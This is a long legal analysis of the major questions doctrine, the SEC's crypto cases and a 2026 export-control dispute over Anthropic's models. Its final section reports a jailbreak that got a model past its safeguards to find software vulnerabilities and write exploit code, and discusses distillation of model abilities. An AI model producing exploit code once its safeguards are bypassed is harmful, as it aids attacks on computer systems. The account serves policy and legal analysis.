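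Gorsuch and Barrett agreed on the result but disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional power to make laws, so the government loses unless the statute clearly grants the power it claims. Barrett treats it as common sense about how Congress writes. She expects Congress to make the largest decisions itself, but would not reject the most natural reading of a statute to enforce that expectation. When the best reading supports the government without being explicit, Gorsuch would probably rule against the government and Barrett for it. Troutner (2026) notes in *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* that Barrett would also accept less direct evidence, such as a history of similar actions.

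Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented. He accepted the doctrine and considered four signs close to those described above, but did not treat failed bills as a separate sign. He argued that the power was not new, because President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971 and defended it under IEEPA's predecessor, which had the same wording. Gorsuch replied that this was one use in 85 years. They agreed that tariffs are within a president's expertise. Kavanaugh considered "regulate importation" a prominent grant of power rather than an obscure provision, while Gorsuch answered that even a prominent phrase can be too general. The two justices accepted nearly the same list of signs but reached opposite answers on most of them.

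### Whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs

Kavanaugh also argued that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs. Congress often deliberately gives presidents broad powers there because it can't predict what other countries will do, so demanding precise language would misread its intentions. He pointed out that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), for instance, it upheld President Reagan's suspension of American claims against Iran, although it found no statute specifically authorizing the suspension.

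Roberts avoided a general answer, but held that an exception made no sense for tariffs because everyone agreed that in peacetime the power to impose them belongs to Congress alone. Gorsuch proposed a test under which the doctrine applies normally when the President has only the power Congress gave him, and less strongly when he also has some constitutional power of his own, as he does over the armed forces. He noted that *Dames & Moore* had relied partly on the Court's view, right or wrong, that Reagan had some independent power to settle claims, whereas Trump conceded that he had none to impose tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch thought Kavanaugh's exception far too wide, since the Court had applied the doctrine to climate change and the pandemic, which were international problems too.

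Kavanaugh replied that nobody has settled which powers a president holds independently, so a test that depends on the answer would be chaotic. Both objections seem right, because almost any large economic measure involves foreign affairs and the boundaries of presidential power are vague. But Gorsuch's test at least gives judges something in the Constitution to argue about, while "foreign affairs" could cover nearly everything a president wants to do.

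By Hunton's count, three justices would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs statutes and three more don't accept it as a separate rule, so there may be no majority for using it against a president in that field. But Kagan's group still voted against the tariffs on an ordinary reading of the statute, so the government may lose a case even if it persuades the Court that the doctrine doesn't apply.

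### What remains open

*Learning Resources* makes it fairly clear that the doctrine can apply to a president as well as an agency. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to the president, and the dissenters did not claim that presidents are exempt simply because they are presidents. How lower courts should use the doctrine is much less clear, because the justices describe it so differently. Troutner reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania has already relied on the doctrine to reject the Trump administration's claim that it can detain undocumented immigrants without a bond hearing, however long they have lived in the country. In the Ninth Circuit, Judge Wardlaw seemed to read the tariff decision as requiring a clear statement, which is closer to Gorsuch's view than to Barrett's.

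National security is the hardest area to predict. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) applies Gorsuch's test to several other powers by asking what authority the President would have without the statute. The President can point to his own responsibility for defense when the government blocks a Chinese company from buying an American chip maker, but, as with tariffs, he has to rely on Congress's power over foreign commerce when the government stops an American company from selling civilian technology abroad.

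Del Terzo treats the Biden administration's 2022 controls on advanced chips as a mixed case. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is more specific than IEEPA and was passed by Congress to give export controls a permanent basis. But the controls affect hundreds of billions of dollars of trade, and many of the chips have civilian uses. He thinks the government's position is stronger for technology with clear military uses, and weaker where it relies on the Act's open-ended reference to foreign policy.

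The government also has a stronger argument for export controls than it had for tariffs. The majority could say that IEEPA never mentioned taxes. A statute written to control exports plainly allows the government to stop some of them, so the dispute is about how far that power extends and what it covers. A general-purpose AI model would be hard to place under Del Terzo's distinction, because the same weights can do a company's bookkeeping and help an engineer design a weapon.

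## Agency notice and changes of position, and how the crypto cases ended

An agency can be right about what a statute covers and still lose because of how it acted. In the crypto cases, companies argued that they could not have known the securities laws applied to them, and that the SEC had never properly explained its position. The first argument never won a case, and the second won once, in January 2025, a week before a new administration took office.

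### Fair notice

Constitutional due process forbids the government from punishing people who could not have known their conduct was unlawful. To decide whether notice was fair, courts ask what a person of ordinary intelligence would have understood at the time from the statute, the court decisions on it and the agency's official statements. Courts require less notice in civil cases than in criminal ones because the consequences are less severe.

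Two Supreme Court rulings in one dispute over television show how the Court treats an agency's change of policy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had for years tolerated isolated swear words on air. In 2004 it tightened its policy, then ruled that Fox and ABC had broken the indecency rules in programs they broadcast in 2002 and 2003. In 2009 the Court held that the FCC could change its policy if it acknowledged the change, gave good reasons and considered the people who had relied on the old policy. It did not have to prove that the new policy was better. In 2012 the Court threw out the rulings against both networks because they had no notice of the stricter policy when they aired the programs.

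Crypto companies could not point to an official change of this kind. The Howey test dated from 1946, and the SEC had said in its DAO Report of July 2017 that tokens could be securities. LBRY argued that it had never held an initial coin offering, a one-time public sale to launch a token, and that the SEC had previously pursued only companies that had. Judge Barbadoro answered that nobody had ever limited the Howey test in that way. Terraform relied on remarks by individual SEC officials, and Judge Rakoff replied that it was complaining about "a position that the SEC never adopted".

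Coinbase made the most careful version of the argument, though in an unusual setting, a challenge to the SEC's refusal to write the crypto rules it had requested. Coinbase told the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, that the refusal denied it fair notice. It quoted SEC Chair Gary Gensler, who told Congress in May 2021 that only Congress could really bring greater investor protection to crypto exchanges, and said that August that there was already "a lot of clarity" about the law. Judge Thomas Ambro (2025), in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, answered that commissioners and staff do not speak for the agency. Coinbase had said the same in February 2021, in a document it filed before selling its shares to the public.

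Coinbase's better point was that a company can know that some tokens are securities without knowing which ones. Ambro thought an agency doesn't have to list every application of a statute in advance. If the SEC applied the Howey test to a particular token in a way that departed from its past conduct, the company could raise fair notice as a defense when the SEC sued.

Coinbase raised the defense in the SEC's suit against it, but the suit ended without a final ruling on it. The defense would have been stronger for Coinbase than for Kik, because Kik had promoted its own token while Coinbase listed tokens made by other companies. Judges in the same courthouse also disagreed about exchange sales when they finally considered them in July 2023. The SEC could fairly reply that the law applies even when it is unsettled, and that a company that takes a risk on an open question can't claim surprise.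 But that reply is less convincing because the SEC would not say whether it considered ether, the second-largest token, a security.

### The SEC and Ether

The developers of Ethereum sold Ether to the public in 2014 to pay for building the network, which did not yet exist. The sale looked much like Kik's. In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that reviews company disclosures, said in a speech that, leaving that first sale aside, current sales of Ether were not securities transactions because the network had become decentralized. He said he was speaking only for himself, but companies treated the speech as guidance, and the Commission neither adopted nor rejected it.

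In September 2022 Ethereum switched to staking to confirm its transactions, and Gensler suggested that this could make a token look more like a security. The SEC's enforcement staff opened a formal investigation of Ethereum in March 2023, and a month later Gensler declined to tell a House committee whether Ether was a security. In May 2024 the SEC let stock exchanges use their rules for commodity funds to list funds that hold Ether. In June it told Consensys, an Ethereum software company, that it had closed the investigation. The Commission first took an official position in March 2026, when it named Ether as a commodity.

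The statute and the Howey test stayed the same throughout. Under Ambro's reasoning, nobody had a good fair-notice complaint, because the Commission had never contradicted an official position. That is a sound rule for courts, which would otherwise have to treat every speech as law. But it also lets an agency avoid contradicting itself by taking no position, and businesses had only one official's speech to guide them for nearly eight years. The SEC never sued anyone for selling Ether, so no judge had to decide whether relying on Hinman's speech was reasonable.

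### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone ask an agency to write a rule. The agency may refuse, but a court can set the refusal aside as "arbitrary" if the agency doesn't show that it considered the request. Judges apply this standard very lightly to refusals, because an agency knows its own budget and priorities. They consider only the reasons the agency gave when it refused, not better ones its lawyers think of later.

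Coinbase petitioned the SEC in July 2022 for rules on when tokens are securities and how a company could comply if they were. The petition listed several practical problems. People use tokens to pay network fees and to vote, which they could hardly do if every transfer had to pass through a registered broker and exchange. A decentralized network often has nobody who can register the token or make disclosures. Brokers must keep customers' securities in their possession or control, but the SEC's staff generally didn't accept that holding the private keys, the passwords that move a token, counted as possession. And by Coinbase's account, the rules on brokers' reserves could require a broker's parent company to put up a dollar of its own for every dollar of tokens the broker held for customers.

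After nine months without an answer to its petition, Coinbase asked the Third Circuit to order one. In June 2023, with the petition still pending, the SEC sued Coinbase for operating without registration. That December, the SEC denied the petition in a single paragraph, explaining that it disagreed that existing law was unworkable for crypto, had other priorities, and might learn more from work already under way.

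On January 13, 2025, Ambro and two colleagues unanimously held that any of the three reasons could have been enough if the SEC had explained it. But the Commission had rejected all of Coinbase's practical objections in one sentence, an explanation Ambro called "vacuous", and had supported its claim of other priorities by pointing to its whole list of pending rules. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's victories in court proved the law was workable, but the judges could not consider this argument because the Commission hadn't made it in its order.

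Coinbase's victory was narrow. The judges sent its petition back to the SEC for a fuller answer but refused to order the agency to write rules. Ambro contrasted Coinbase, whose interests were mainly economic, with workers exposed to hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. In 2002 the Third Circuit ordered the workplace safety agency to speed up its rule on the chemical, after the agency had spent almost ten years on it and said it might need another ten or twenty. In Coinbase's case, the court would probably have accepted a well-reasoned statement that the SEC wanted more information or had more urgent work.

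### Regulation by enforcement

Critics called the SEC's approach "regulation by enforcement", meaning that it made policy by suing companies instead of writing rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Coinbase v. SEC Third Circuit* (2024) argued that by avoiding rulemaking, the SEC deprived companies of fair notice and the public of the chance to comment.

Judge Stephanos Bibas joined Ambro's opinion but also wrote his own, which went much further. He compared a stock market with a blockchain. When somebody buys a share, the broker holds the customer's assets, the exchange matches the orders, and a clearinghouse steps between buyer and seller in case one fails to pay. Each has rules suited to its own risk, so a clearinghouse has to keep reserves that would make little sense for an exchange. A blockchain settles trades automatically, without these intermediaries. Bibas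 accepted that some tokens, such as The DAO's, were just schemes for evading securities law, but thought the old rules fitted others badly. According to Ropes & Gray's *Third Circuit Coinbase Decision Pressures SEC on Crypto Rulemaking* (2025), he saw a serious constitutional problem in an agency that keeps suing companies but "will not tell them how to comply".

The law firm Steptoe predicted in *Crypto Wine and Ill Fitting Regulatory Bottles* that this separate opinion would matter more than the ruling. But Bibas wrote only for himself, and he said the question he addressed was not yet before the court.

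The main authority on the other side is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). A utility company's managers bought its preferred stock while the SEC was considering a plan to reorganize the company. The SEC would not let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, although no rule forbade such purchases. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected the decision because the SEC had given a bad reason for it. The SEC then reached the same result for a better reason, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Justice Murphy, who had written *Howey* the year before, explained that an agency can't foresee every problem and must be able to act by general rule or by individual order. Other agencies also work largely through individual cases, and the National Labor Relations Board has made nearly all its law that way.

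Ambro noted that *Chenery* doesn't let an agency use a lawsuit to announce a broad new rule that departs from its past practice and then punish people for earlier conduct. A company can raise that objection when the agency sues, but can't use it to force the agency to write rules.

Defenders of the SEC also say that tokens are too varied for a general rule, and that promoters would design their sales to fall just outside any precise one. In March 2026, 14 months after its leadership changed, the SEC published a general interpretation that named specific tokens, so it could have been clearer earlier. But under that interpretation, whether securities law applies still depends on what each seller promised and how, and the SEC accepts that some tokens won't fit any of its categories. More guidance would have helped companies such as Coinbase decide what to list, but it would not have removed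 the need for a judge.

### How the cases ended

By early 2025 an appeals court seemed likely to settle whether resales on an exchange can be investment contracts. A company normally must wait for a final judgment to appeal, but a district judge may certify an important legal question for an earlier appeal if there is real room for disagreement. On January 7 Judge Failla certified the question in *SEC v. Coinbase* and paused the case. Coinbase still needed permission to appeal from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

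That court never had to answer, because on February 27 the SEC and Coinbase agreed to end the suit. The day after the new president's inauguration, Acting SEC Chairman Mark Uyeda had set up a task force to produce clearer crypto policy. The Commission said it agreed to end the suit to help reform its approach to crypto, not because of any view on the merits. It ended its suit against Kraken on March 27 and its suit against Binance on May 29. The three companies paid no penalties in these suits, and the terms bar the SEC from bringing the same claims again.

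The new administration could abandon a pending lawsuit with a short filing, but it needed a judge's consent to change a final judgment. This made the Ripple case harder to end, because Judge Torres had already entered a final judgment and both sides had appealed. In the spring of 2025, the SEC and Ripple agreed that Ripple would pay only $50 million of its $125 million penalty, and they asked her to lift the order against further unregistered sales. She refused in June because the parties' agreement was not a good enough reason to undo a judgment. They withdrew their appeals on August 7, and her judgment stands in full.

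Terraform's case also ended without an appeal on the question. A jury found the company and Do Kwon liable for fraud in April 2024, and they settled for about $4.5 billion that June, most of which the bankrupt company could not pay.

So no federal appeals court ruled in any of these suits on whether a secondary sale of a token is an investment contract, and none appears to have done so in a private suit either. The Second Circuit heard token buyers' claims against Binance and Coinbase but decided other questions, such as whether the trades took place in the United States. The nearest appellate ruling is *Hocking v. Dubois* (1989), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a man's purchase of a Hawaii condominium from its previous owners, together with a rent-pooling arrangement, could be an investment contract. He had a rental agreement, which token buyers usually lack.

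### The SEC's present position

During 2025, SEC staff issued statements that particular crypto assets and activities, including meme coins (tokens based on internet jokes), certain dollar stablecoins and some forms of staking, did not involve securities. These statements had no legal force. The Commission itself took a position in the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which took effect on March 23.

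The interpretation sorts tokens into five groups. Digital commodities take their value from a working network and from supply and demand. Digital collectibles resemble art or trading cards, and digital tools work as tickets or memberships. None of these three is itself a security. Stablecoins may or may not be securities, and a digital security is an ordinary security, such as a share, recorded on a blockchain. The Commission named 16 digital commodities in its main list, including Bitcoin, Ether, XRP, SOL and ADA. SOL and ADA were among the 13 tokens in the Commission's abandoned case against Coinbase. A footnote adds LBRY's token, which is consistent with LBRY's defeat because the judge ruled on the company's sales and not on the token.

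The SEC still says that any token can be sold as part of an investment contract if the issuer promises work from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit. The investment contract lasts until the token "separates" from those promises because the issuer has kept or plainly abandoned them. Until then, a resale on an exchange can also be a securities transaction.

Suppose Northgate, the invented storage company, announced when its network opened that it had built everything it promised. A woman who buys $1,000 of its tokens on an exchange five years later is not buying an investment contract, and the exchange need not register because of that token. If Northgate never said it was finished and is still carrying out its original plan, her purchase may be a securities transaction. It doesn't matter whether she knows who the seller is, although that question was close to decisive for Torres.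 The SEC also says that the investment contract passes to later buyers until separation. This is close to the theory Judge Jackson rejected in the Binance case, so the agency hasn't simply adopted the industry's position.

The interpretation does not replace the Howey test. A judge in a private suit can disagree with it, and after *Loper Bright* courts give it only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Gensler had said in October 2023 that the vast majority of crypto assets probably met the test, so critics can call the new view a reversal. But few people can challenge it in court, because it mostly relieves companies of duties. It would matter more if a later Commission returned to the old view, because a company sued over what it did in 2026 could cite the Commission's own official statement in a fair-notice defense like the one that succeeded for Fox and ABC.

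The SEC began turning this position into rules on August 18, 2026, when it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would exempt certain token sales from registration (SEC, 2026). According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026), an issuer could certify that it had finished or permanently stopped its promised work, and the SEC could dispute the certificate. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) warned companies not to rely on the proposal, because nothing takes effect until the Commission votes again. The proposal came four years after Coinbase's petition and answers only part of it. Paul Atkins, the chairman who proposed it, has compared the earlier approach to forcing a square peg into a round hole (Reed Smith, *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”*,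 2026).

### What Congress has done

Congress has settled part of the question. The GENIUS Act, which became law on July 18, 2025, sets up a system of approved issuers for payment stablecoins, which are tokens that people use to pay and can redeem for a fixed sum. Under the Act, a payment stablecoin from an approved issuer is not a security, and approved issuers may not pay people interest for holding one. The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or sooner if regulators finish their rules early enough.

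The Clarity Act, the broader bill, passed the House in July 2025. Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed Legislative Delays Threaten Crypto Market Structure Framework* reports that the bill cleared the Senate Banking Committee on May 14, 2026 and then stalled, mainly over rewards on crypto deposits and over ethics rules. Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) reports that many Democrats wanted restrictions aimed at President Trump's own crypto businesses. A bipartisan proposal would have barred federal elected officials from issuing tokens and required them to sell related holdings or put them in a blind trust, but the White House had not responded by September 10.

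Five days later the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to end debate on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) notes that senators never voted on the bill's rules against market manipulation. In mid-November, Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) still treated passage in 2026 as an open question. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

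### The timeline

| Date | Event | Years since the DAO Report | Source of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2017 | SEC publishes the DAO Report | 0 | SEC |
| March 24, 2020 | Judge bars Telegram's token delivery | 2.7 | Court |
| September 30, 2020 | SEC wins against Kik | 3.2 | Court |
| November 7, 2022 | SEC wins against LBRY | 5.3 | Court |
| July 13, 2023 | Torres divides Ripple's sales | 6.0 | Court |
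| March 27, 2024 | Failla lets most of the Coinbase case proceed | 6.7 | Court |
| January 13, 2025 | Third Circuit orders the SEC to explain itself | 7.5 | Court |
| February 27, 2025 | SEC drops the Coinbase case | 7.6 | New administration |
| March 27, 2025 | SEC drops the Kraken case | 7.7 | New administration |
| May 29, 2025 | SEC drops the Binance case | 7.8 | New administration |
| July 18, 2025 | GENIUS Act becomes law | 8.0 | Congress |
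| August 7, 2025 | Ripple and the SEC withdraw their appeals | 8.0 | New administration, after a court refused their settlement |
| March 23, 2026 | SEC and CFTC interpretation takes effect | 8.7 | New administration |
| September 15, 2026 | Clarity Act fails to advance | 9.1 | Congress |

Judges took about three to five years to decide the easier cases, in which a company had sold its own new token to raise money. After nearly seven years, the only rulings on exchange sales came from trial courts, and they conflicted, partly because the SEC did not sue Coinbase and Binance until June 2023. The new administration ended both suits within about four months of taking office. Congress acted after eight years, and only on stablecoins, where the courts had disagreed least.

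Some of these outcomes are more permanent than others. The judgments against Kik, LBRY and Ripple bind those companies whoever runs the SEC, and only Congress can repeal the GENIUS Act. The SEC cannot bring the dismissed claims against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance again. But a future Commission could withdraw the 2026 interpretation and sue over later sales, and the question about exchange buyers would still be open.

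## Worked case: is using an AI model from abroad an export?

Courts spent years on the crypto classification questions, while the first dispute over access to a frontier model lasted 18 days in June 2026 and ended before any judge had ruled. The dispute still matters because the Commerce Department kept the option of sending the developer, Anthropic, another letter like the one that started it.

### From release to withdrawal

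Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, it would need a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto, a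 French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. He dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked. On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

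*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the terms. The firm represented an Anthropic customer in a suit over the June 12 letter. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he gave no criteria for deciding whether either had happened.

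### Two accounts of the flaw

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whom Rozenshtein (2026) quotes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

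In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. The company later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

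Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models, so others could repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position, and Lutnick gave no details of the flaw in his letter. The government's better argument is that a small hole in Fable 5's filters could be an early sign of a larger one. By Anthropic's own description, Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind filters, and Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. That is a reason to worry about the next jailbreak, but the one in the Amazon report seems to have given attackers little they didn't already have.

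### The authorities Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used the power in the Act before.

Section 4817 lets the Commerce Secretary control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, such as telling a person that he needs a license, as an is-informed letter does. But the U.S. Code limits this power to technology that an interagency process has already identified, and that process must include public comment. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs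 export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Is-informed letters in general may not need that review, but his claim is hard to reconcile with section 4817. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had asked Lutnick about the same gap in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

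Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using this power on anything exempt under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, including informational materials. The Harvard Law Review describes the informational-materials exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. That is right about the regulations, but section 4817 does contain the limit. If a model or its answers count as informational materials, section 4817 can't support the letter.

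Section 744.22(b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. BIS can do this without an interagency process or public comment. The section applies to any item the regulations cover, even if it is not on the control list. Officials review license applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement comes close to a ban.

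The difficulty is that Lutnick used a provision about a few countries to require a license for the whole world. BIS could answer that Anthropic could not tell a paralegal in Toronto from a Russian officer posing as one. But most consumer websites have the same problem, and "specific exports" would mean very little if it could cover every export to everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that earlier is-informed letters usually concerned particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment.

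Both provisions also depend on the word "export". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations set out how far Commerce has used the authority Congress gave it. Even if the Act allows Commerce to control more, a letter issued under the regulations can cover only what they define as an export, unless Commerce changes the definition.

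### Export, release and technology

An export, in the ordinary sense, is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" by any method. Mailing a machine part to Toronto is an export, and so is emailing its drawings there.

A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The regulations expressly exclude object code, the version that a computer runs, from the definition.

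Technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. Seeing the outside of a jet engine is not a release if the view doesn't reveal how to make or repair one.

Technology means "information necessary for" developing, producing, using, installing, maintaining or repairing an item. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Defense Department page that reproduces the definition, adds that the information may take any form, from a conversation to a blueprint. The regulations don't cover information that doesn't meet the definition.

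Suppose three Canadian citizens are using or working on Fable 5 on June 11. A paralegal in Toronto asks it to summarize a lease. Her colleague in Chicago, who has a work visa, asks it the same thing. An engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opens the model weights file to fix a fault. The paralegal receives an export only if something leaves the United States. The other two can receive only a deemed export, which requires someone to release technology or source code.

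### The weights

The weights best fit the definitions. Commerce treated them as technology in the Diffusion Rule, which it has since abandoned, although the published regulations still included a provision on model weights in August 2026. The fate of the rule matters less because section 744.22(b) does not depend on the control list. If Anthropic had sent the weights to Toronto, that would clearly have been a transmission out of the country, and BIS could have required a license if the risk of diversion was high enough.

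The engineer in San Francisco is a harder case. The weights are arguably the information needed to run the model, which would make them technology, and according to the Harvard Law Review, an employee's direct access to them is probably a release. The counterargument is that weights resemble object code, since a computer runs them and nobody can read them. On that view, Anthropic needs a license to send the weights to Canada, but not to let a Canadian work on them in California.

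Whichever view is right, a control on the weights alone would not have affected the paralegal or her colleague, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would have affected foreign employees, possibly including researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the flaw. Over time, it could also make it hard for American developers to hire from abroad.

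### The model as an item

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that if the letter controlled the models themselves, and not just their weights or source code, it was the first time Commerce had done so. The regulations include "models" in their list of forms that technology can take, but this gives little support for controlling AI models themselves. The word has been there since at least 1996, beside blueprints and diagrams, and probably refers to things like a scale model of a wing, which can show an engineer how to build the wing. Whatever its form, the information has to be necessary for making or using some item, and Lutnick didn't say in his letter which items Fable 5 was necessary for.

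Commerce could argue more simply that a model is software, and that the regulations cover all software in the United States unless an exclusion applies. That seems right, but it shows only that a model can be exported, not that using one from abroad exports it. Similarly, Coinbase's Wallet app did not make the company a broker, even for tokens that were plausibly sold as securities.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models in its temporary category for newly controlled items, once it had worked out which technical features concerned it. Other developers would then know whether their own models were covered, whereas Lutnick's letter identified only two of Anthropic's models as covered.

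### A single answer

If a user in Toronto asks for a working exploit and Fable 5 writes one, text has crossed the border and a foreigner has read it. This fits the ordinary meanings of "export" and "release", so the remaining question is whether the text is "technology".

Using an AI model from abroad could sometimes be an export. The regulations control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein notes that information necessary to develop such items arguably falls within the definition. Detailed instructions for building a controlled tool might therefore need a license, whether a person or a model wrote them. An answer that only helps with the task may not be "necessary" for it, and the exclusion for published material would cover much of what a model repeats from public sources.

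The paralegal's summary of a lease isn't technology under any interpretation, and most chatbot requests are more like hers than like the exploit. Yet the letter covered every foreign user and every answer. To defend that, Commerce would have to argue that preventing a few dangerous answers required stopping all foreign use, and the strength of that argument would depend on how well Anthropic's filters worked. The Harvard Law Review objects that answers nobody has asked for yet are only potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Export licensing is preventive, since a company needs the license before it ships. But the official reviewing an application normally knows what the item is, and here the item would be whatever a user might someday ask for.

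### Remote access

The letter depends on the remaining theory, that using the model is itself an export, whatever the answer contains. The evidence against this theory comes mainly from BIS.

According to Mayer Brown, BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that foreigners' remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The regulations bar anyone from treating an advisory opinion as a ruling that an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning covered by them. This weakens the opinions only slightly, because they addressed whether an activity is an export, not whether an item is covered. Under *Skidmore*, courts give more weight to an agency's reading if it has been consistent, and the bureau's consistent reading that such remote use is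 not an export hurts the government.

The opinions predate modern chatbots, and Commerce could reasonably argue that they don't apply to frontier models. Rented accounting software processes the customer's own data, while a frontier model may give her knowledge she never had. This difference is real, but it concerns what the answers contain, so it supports controlling dangerous answers better than it supports controlling access to the model.

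BIS revised its definitions in 2016, partly to deal with cloud computing, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). The Harvard Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because the person has to learn the technology. Likewise, a company can store an unclassified controlled file on a server in many foreign countries without exporting it, if it encrypts the file from end to end to the required standard and gives no outsider the key. If a file that is physically abroad has not been exported because nobody there can read it, it is hard to see how a model that stays in the United States has been exported to a paralegal who can't see its weights, design or code.

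The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access to the items it regulates. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and a vote in 2026 is little evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The bill does show that the common understanding before June was that existing law did not cover remote access. It was still pending when Lutnick withdrew his letter.

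Commerce's best argument from the text may rest on neither authority Lutnick cited. Since December 2024 the regulations have treated a software key, a code that lets a customer use a program, like the program itself, so sending the key abroad needs a license if sending the program would. Anthropic's customers connect with an account or a key, so Commerce could say that giving one to a foreigner needs the same license as giving him the model. The regulation doesn't specify where the program has to be running. But it discusses keys and renewals for software that a company exports, and the wider reading would require licenses for many foreign subscriptions to cloud software. BIS probably wouldn't have made that change without withdrawing its opinions.

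### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it learns some of the other's abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. Commerce could therefore argue that access to a model transfers the technology, even if the weights are never sent abroad.

The Harvard Law Review replies by comparing a chatbot conversation to sharing object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it shouldn't make a chatbot conversation one. This reply is good for the colleague in Chicago but weaker for the paralegal in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is an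 ordinary export. But the paralegal hasn't received any code, so Commerce would still have to explain what was sent to her.

Distillation also depends on volume. If a laboratory needed 10 million answers to copy a useful part of Fable 5's abilities, a paralegal who asked 20 questions on each of 250 working days a year would take 2,000 years to collect them. A laboratory with 5,000 fake accounts, each asking 100 questions a day, would take 20 days. The risk of distillation is therefore a good reason to identify and block bulk users, and perhaps to treat a large collection of answers as technology for developing another model, but a poor reason to treat every login as an export.

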